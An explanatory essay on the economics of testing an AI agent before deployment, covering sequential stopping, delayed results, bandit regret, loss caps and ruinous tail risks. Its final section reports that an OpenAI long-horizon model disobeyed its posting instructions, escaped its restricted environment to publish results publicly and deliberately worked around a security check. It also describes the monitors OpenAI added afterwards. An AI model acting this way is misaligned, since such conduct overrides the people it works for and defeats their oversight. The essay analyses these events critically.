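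The test is therefore worth having even though she will probably reject the agent. If the vendor charged more than $800 for the test, she should keep the manager without running it. Knowing the agent's ability perfectly on the first day would be worth about $2,370, so the best test is worth about a third of that. If her first guess had been that the agent would earn $2,000 a month less than the manager, four months of testing would be worth about $4, because the result would almost never change her mind.

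If each result arrives three months late, she loses another three months of use. Three months of testing is then slightly better than four, and the value drops to about $500. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) makes the same correction for clinical trials, where patients treated while a trial is running can't benefit from its results.

### Stopping early

So far the owner has fixed the length of the test in advance, but she could instead look at the results as they arrive and stop when she has seen enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard way to do this during the Second World War. After each result, the tester calculates how much more likely the whole record is if the agent is good than if it is bad, and stops when that ratio is high or low enough.

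Under the earlier assumption, a good agent is profitable in four months out of five and a bad one in half of them. A profitable month multiplies the ratio by 1.6, and an unprofitable one by 0.4. To keep both kinds of error at about 5%, the owner accepts the agent when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Seven profitable months in a row would be enough to accept the agent, and four unprofitable ones in a row would be enough to reject it. The test takes about 15 months on average for a good agent and 14 for a bad one, compared with 28 months for a fixed-length test with the same error rates.

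The owner can't get this saving by running an ordinary significance test every month and stopping at the first significant result. The usual 5% threshold allows for only one look at the data. If she looks every month for a year, an agent exactly as good as the manager will appear significantly better or worse at some point about one time in five. Because she stops on a lucky or unlucky run, the agent's average will also exaggerate the difference. Wald's thresholds allow for repeated looks. A Bayesian estimate doesn't need a correction for them either, as long as it uses every month's result and the prior is right. However, the owner is rarely sure of her prior.

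Even Wald's test would take longer than the 12 months before the newer model arrives. The problem is the 5% error rate. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue that testers too often start from a target error rate or a fixed budget instead of weighing the cost of more data against the cost of a wrong choice. In their example, each observation costs 1, the results have a standard deviation of 100,000, and the prior standard deviation of the new option's advantage is about 45,000. The best fixed plan takes 207 observations. If the true advantage is 2,000, this plan picks the wrong option about 39% of the time, but that mistake loses little compared with most of the mistakes the plan prevents.

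When the tester can stop at any time, the average test length falls to 119 observations, and the expected total cost of data and mistakes falls from about 419 to 195. The tester continues as long as the expected benefit of continuing exceeds that of stopping now. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) applies this comparison to experiments in general, and *Bayesian Sequentially Monitored Multi-arm Experiments with Multiple Comparison Adjustments* (2016) describes a clinical-trial design that chooses between treatments by expected loss each time the data are reviewed. Stopping early requires stronger evidence than stopping late, because an early mistake can be large. The length of the test also becomes hard to plan for. In the example from Chick and colleagues, its standard deviation is 164 observations, more than the average.

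Late results remove much of this advantage. Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response*, divide a trial into three stages. Doctors first recruit patients without any results, then recruit as results come in, and finally stop recruiting and wait for the remaining results. The best plan depends on what the doctors believe at the start. If the new treatment looks much better or much worse than the old one, they should run no trial. If the question is close, they should recruit until the results justify stopping. In intermediate cases, they should recruit a fixed number of patients and stop before the first result arrives. In the paper's example, this middle option disappeared when the delay was halved.

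They apply the model to a real trial of stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. It recruited 1,058 patients in about seven months and followed each for a year, so recruitment ended before anyone had a one-year outcome. The shop's best three-month test has the same problem. January's result would arrive at the end of April, a month after testing ended, so the owner could not use it to cut the test short.

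### Learning while the agent works

Some decisions recur, and the owner or the agent can learn from them on the job. Suppose the shop orders once a week from either of two suppliers. The cost of returned goods becomes clear 13 weeks after each order, and an order from the worse supplier costs $200 more on average. The shop will have placed 13 orders before it learns anything about the first. If it splits them evenly, it loses about $1,300 in that time.

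Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and measure performance by regret, the amount lost compared with always choosing the best option. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, show how to adapt a learning method designed for immediate results. Their version stores late results in a queue for each option and feeds them to the original method as it asks for them. If each option's results vary randomly around a fixed average, and the delay doesn't depend on the result, then

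regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × most results outstanding)

The gap is how much worse an option is than the best one. For the two suppliers, the added term is at most $200 × 13, or $2,600. It grows in proportion to the delay but not with the number of orders, so the shop loses this amount only once, whether it trades for one year or ten. (If delays are random, the term depends mainly on their average and grows very slowly over time.) Going 13 weeks without results is still a large one-time loss for an agent that will be gone in a year.

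Delay does more damage when the averages can change in any way, for example because a supplier lowers its quality after winning regular orders. Delay then multiplies the guaranteed bound on regret instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of orders, a 13-week delay multiplies the bound by √14, or about 3.7. Joulani and colleagues believed this difference between the two settings was real but couldn't prove that no better method exists for bandit problems.

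Later work has tightened the results for the random setting. In *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the added term grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so it rises less than sevenfold when the number of suppliers goes from two to a hundred. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) covers options that share features, such as suppliers described by price, country and delivery time, so a result for one supplier is also evidence about similar ones. If the delay is unrelated to the result, the added term is again proportional to the expected delay, however many features there are.

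If the delay depends on the result, the penalty provably grows with the square root of the number of features, so it is about three times as large with nine features as with one. This can easily happen in a shop, where good orders may sell out within a week while faulty goods take months to come back. The results that have arrived so far will then look better than the ones still to come.

All these guarantees apply to many similar choices, any one of which the shop could survive getting wrong. They don't cover the decision to hand the shop over to an agent, because that is a single choice and the shop might not survive a mistake.

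### When a newer model arrives first

The shop example assumed that the agent would last a year. GPT-4 held the highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but the 17 models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks. A record that takes a year to collect will therefore usually describe a model that several others have overtaken. The median somewhat exaggerates the pace, because Epoch AI counted a model as the new leader even if its gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

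A model that is no longer the best available can still be good enough to run a shop. The owner's decision to deploy it depends on how long she will keep using it.

| Months until she replaces the agent | Best length of test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 to 3 months | $250 |
| 12 | 4 months | $800 |
| 24 | 6 to 7 months | $2,200 |

With only six months of use and results that come three months late, the best test is worth about $60. A vendor's promise to keep the same model available for two years could therefore be worth more to her than a better-designed trial. She would have to weigh that against the profit she might lose by not using a newer model.

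She also needn't start from nothing when she does change models. After a year with one agent, the variance of her estimate has fallen from 1 to 0.25. If changing models shifts her monthly profit by an unknown amount with a variance of 0.1, the variance for the new agent is 0.35, as if she had already watched it for about seven months. If the shift has a variance of 0.5, it is as if she had watched the new agent for only about six weeks. She could estimate this variance from how much profits moved at earlier updates, in her own shop or in others. She could also run both models on the same saved shops, which would measure the difference more precisely than two separate trials.

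Some parts of the record carry over to a new model better than others. A year of trading shows how much profits vary, which suppliers are late and when customers complain, and all of that remains true. Evidence about average performance carries over fairly well if the vendor has made a small change and left the tools and instructions alone. I would trust the record much less on habits that the vendor's training may have changed, such as how the agent behaves when something blocks it.

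### Limited release, loss caps and the way back

The vendor in the example ran the trial at its own expense. Usually the owner has to try the agent in her own shop, where she expects it to make $500 a month less than the manager would. Suppose she must fix the length of the trial in advance, then either keep the agent for the rest of the year or drop it. The best length is one month, but even that loses about $170 on average, because the trial costs $500 and the information from it is worth about $330.

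Now suppose she can drop the agent after one, three or six months. Starting the trial then gains her about $200 on average with the same agent. She can continue after January even if her estimate is as low as about −$360 a month, because continuing doesn't commit her to the remaining eleven months. This gain is the value of reversible use, and it depends on two things.

The first is a low cost of reinstating the manager. The owner would drop the agent after January about 62% of the time, so paying $300 to reinstate the manager would use up nearly all of the gain. Eckermann and Willan similarly conclude that, for new medical treatments, the cost of reversing a decision reduces the value of evidence that arrives after it. The owner should therefore find out before the trial whether the manager would come back and whether anyone could read the agent's records.

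She also needs results soon enough to act on them. If they come three months late, she'll have lost an expected $2,000 by the time January's result arrives at the end of April. Even if that result revealed the agent's ability perfectly, it would be worth only about $1,580 over the remaining eight months, so the trial would lose money on average even though she can drop the agent.

She could cut the expected loss to $50 a month by giving the agent only a tenth of the customers. But she would also learn less, because one unusual customer affects the results more in a small group. Rare problems would also take longer to appear. If the shop handles 1,000 orders a month and something goes badly wrong once in 10,000 orders on average, she has a 70% chance of seeing it within a year of full use, but only an 11% chance in a year with a tenth of the orders. Some harms don't shrink with the number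 of customers. An agent that can read the whole customer database can leak all of it, even if it answers only a tenth of the emails.

A third option is probation with a cap on losses, but the delay can make the cap nearly useless. Suppose the deployer will dismiss the agent once its recorded losses pass $3,000. The agent starts in January and loses $2,000 a month, and each month's loss is recorded three months after the month ends. January's loss appears at the end of April and February's at the end of May, which brings the recorded total to $4,000. By then the agent has worked for five months and lost $10,000.

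A better cap covers what the agent could still lose, including unpaid orders, promised refunds and goods customers might return. If she limits that total to $3,000, counting losses already recorded, the agent has to wait for old commitments to settle before making new ones. This protects her from slow losses as well as fast ones, but it will stop a good agent from buying enough stock for Christmas. Since an agent or its vendor may behave better during probation than afterward, she should lift the limits in steps.

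### Losses too large to average

When the possible losses are ordinary, the owner can compare average profits and pick the option with the higher average. That rule can be disastrous when a rare loss would be large enough to close the shop.

Suppose another agent earns $1,000 a month more than the manager, but has a 0.5% chance each month of causing a $150,000 loss, perhaps by selling a dangerous product. The losses average $750 a month, so the agent is still $250 a month better on average. But if the owner has $60,000 in savings, she has a 6% chance of going bankrupt within a year, and then she can't earn the money back in later months. A chain with a thousand shops and plenty of money might reasonably accept the same odds, as long as the losses were independent. If one flaw in the model could cause losses at all the shops at once, the chain could go bankrupt too.

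Testing is also a poor way to rule out such a loss. To be 95% confident that the monthly chance of one is below 0.5%, she would need about 600 months without an incident. A vendor with a hundred similar shops could collect that many in half a year, but they wouldn't cover a danger that only arises at Christmas.

So she needs a different rule. She can first decide the largest loss she can survive, then give the agent only powers that can't cause a larger one, and compare average profits among the arrangements that remain. She might require a person to approve every new product and supplier, keep the shop's savings in an account the agent can't reach, and buy insurance. These measures work even if she has the probability wrong by a factor of ten. But they cost money every month, and an agent that needs approval for everything may no longer be worth having.

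### A pause at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such a decision. The company had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods and had let some of its staff use it under monitoring. During that use, the model did things that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Its instructions were to post results only to an internal chat channel, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on a public website. It spent about an hour finding a way out of the restricted environment that was supposed to prevent this. Earlier models had given up when they met similar barriers. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately worked around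 a security check that had blocked it.

OpenAI paused internal access after incidents like these. That seems clearly right, and the decision didn't require an estimate of how often the incidents happened. A few cases were enough to show that the model could get past a barrier the company had relied on, so the possible losses were larger than the company had thought. The older models' clean record had also been misleading. They had stayed inside the barrier partly because they stopped trying, and it had never been tested by an hour of determined effort.

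The company then built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to keep following its instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. The company also added a monitor that follows the whole run, because each action could look acceptable even when the sequence was not. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user whether to continue.

The evidence for resuming was weaker than the evidence for pausing. OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The post gives no counts or rates. The replays used known incidents, so they are weak evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing again.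 One of the misses that OpenAI rated as low severity was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop. It did no harm because it happened to time out before running, not because the safeguards stopped it.

OpenAI restored only limited access and kept the monitoring. A wider release would have been hard to justify on this evidence. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, which is encouraging, but this is the company's own account of a short period.

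The pause also couldn't undo the leak. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. The method was a useful training trick, so the leak did little harm, but switching off the model would have come just as late if it had leaked a customer database.
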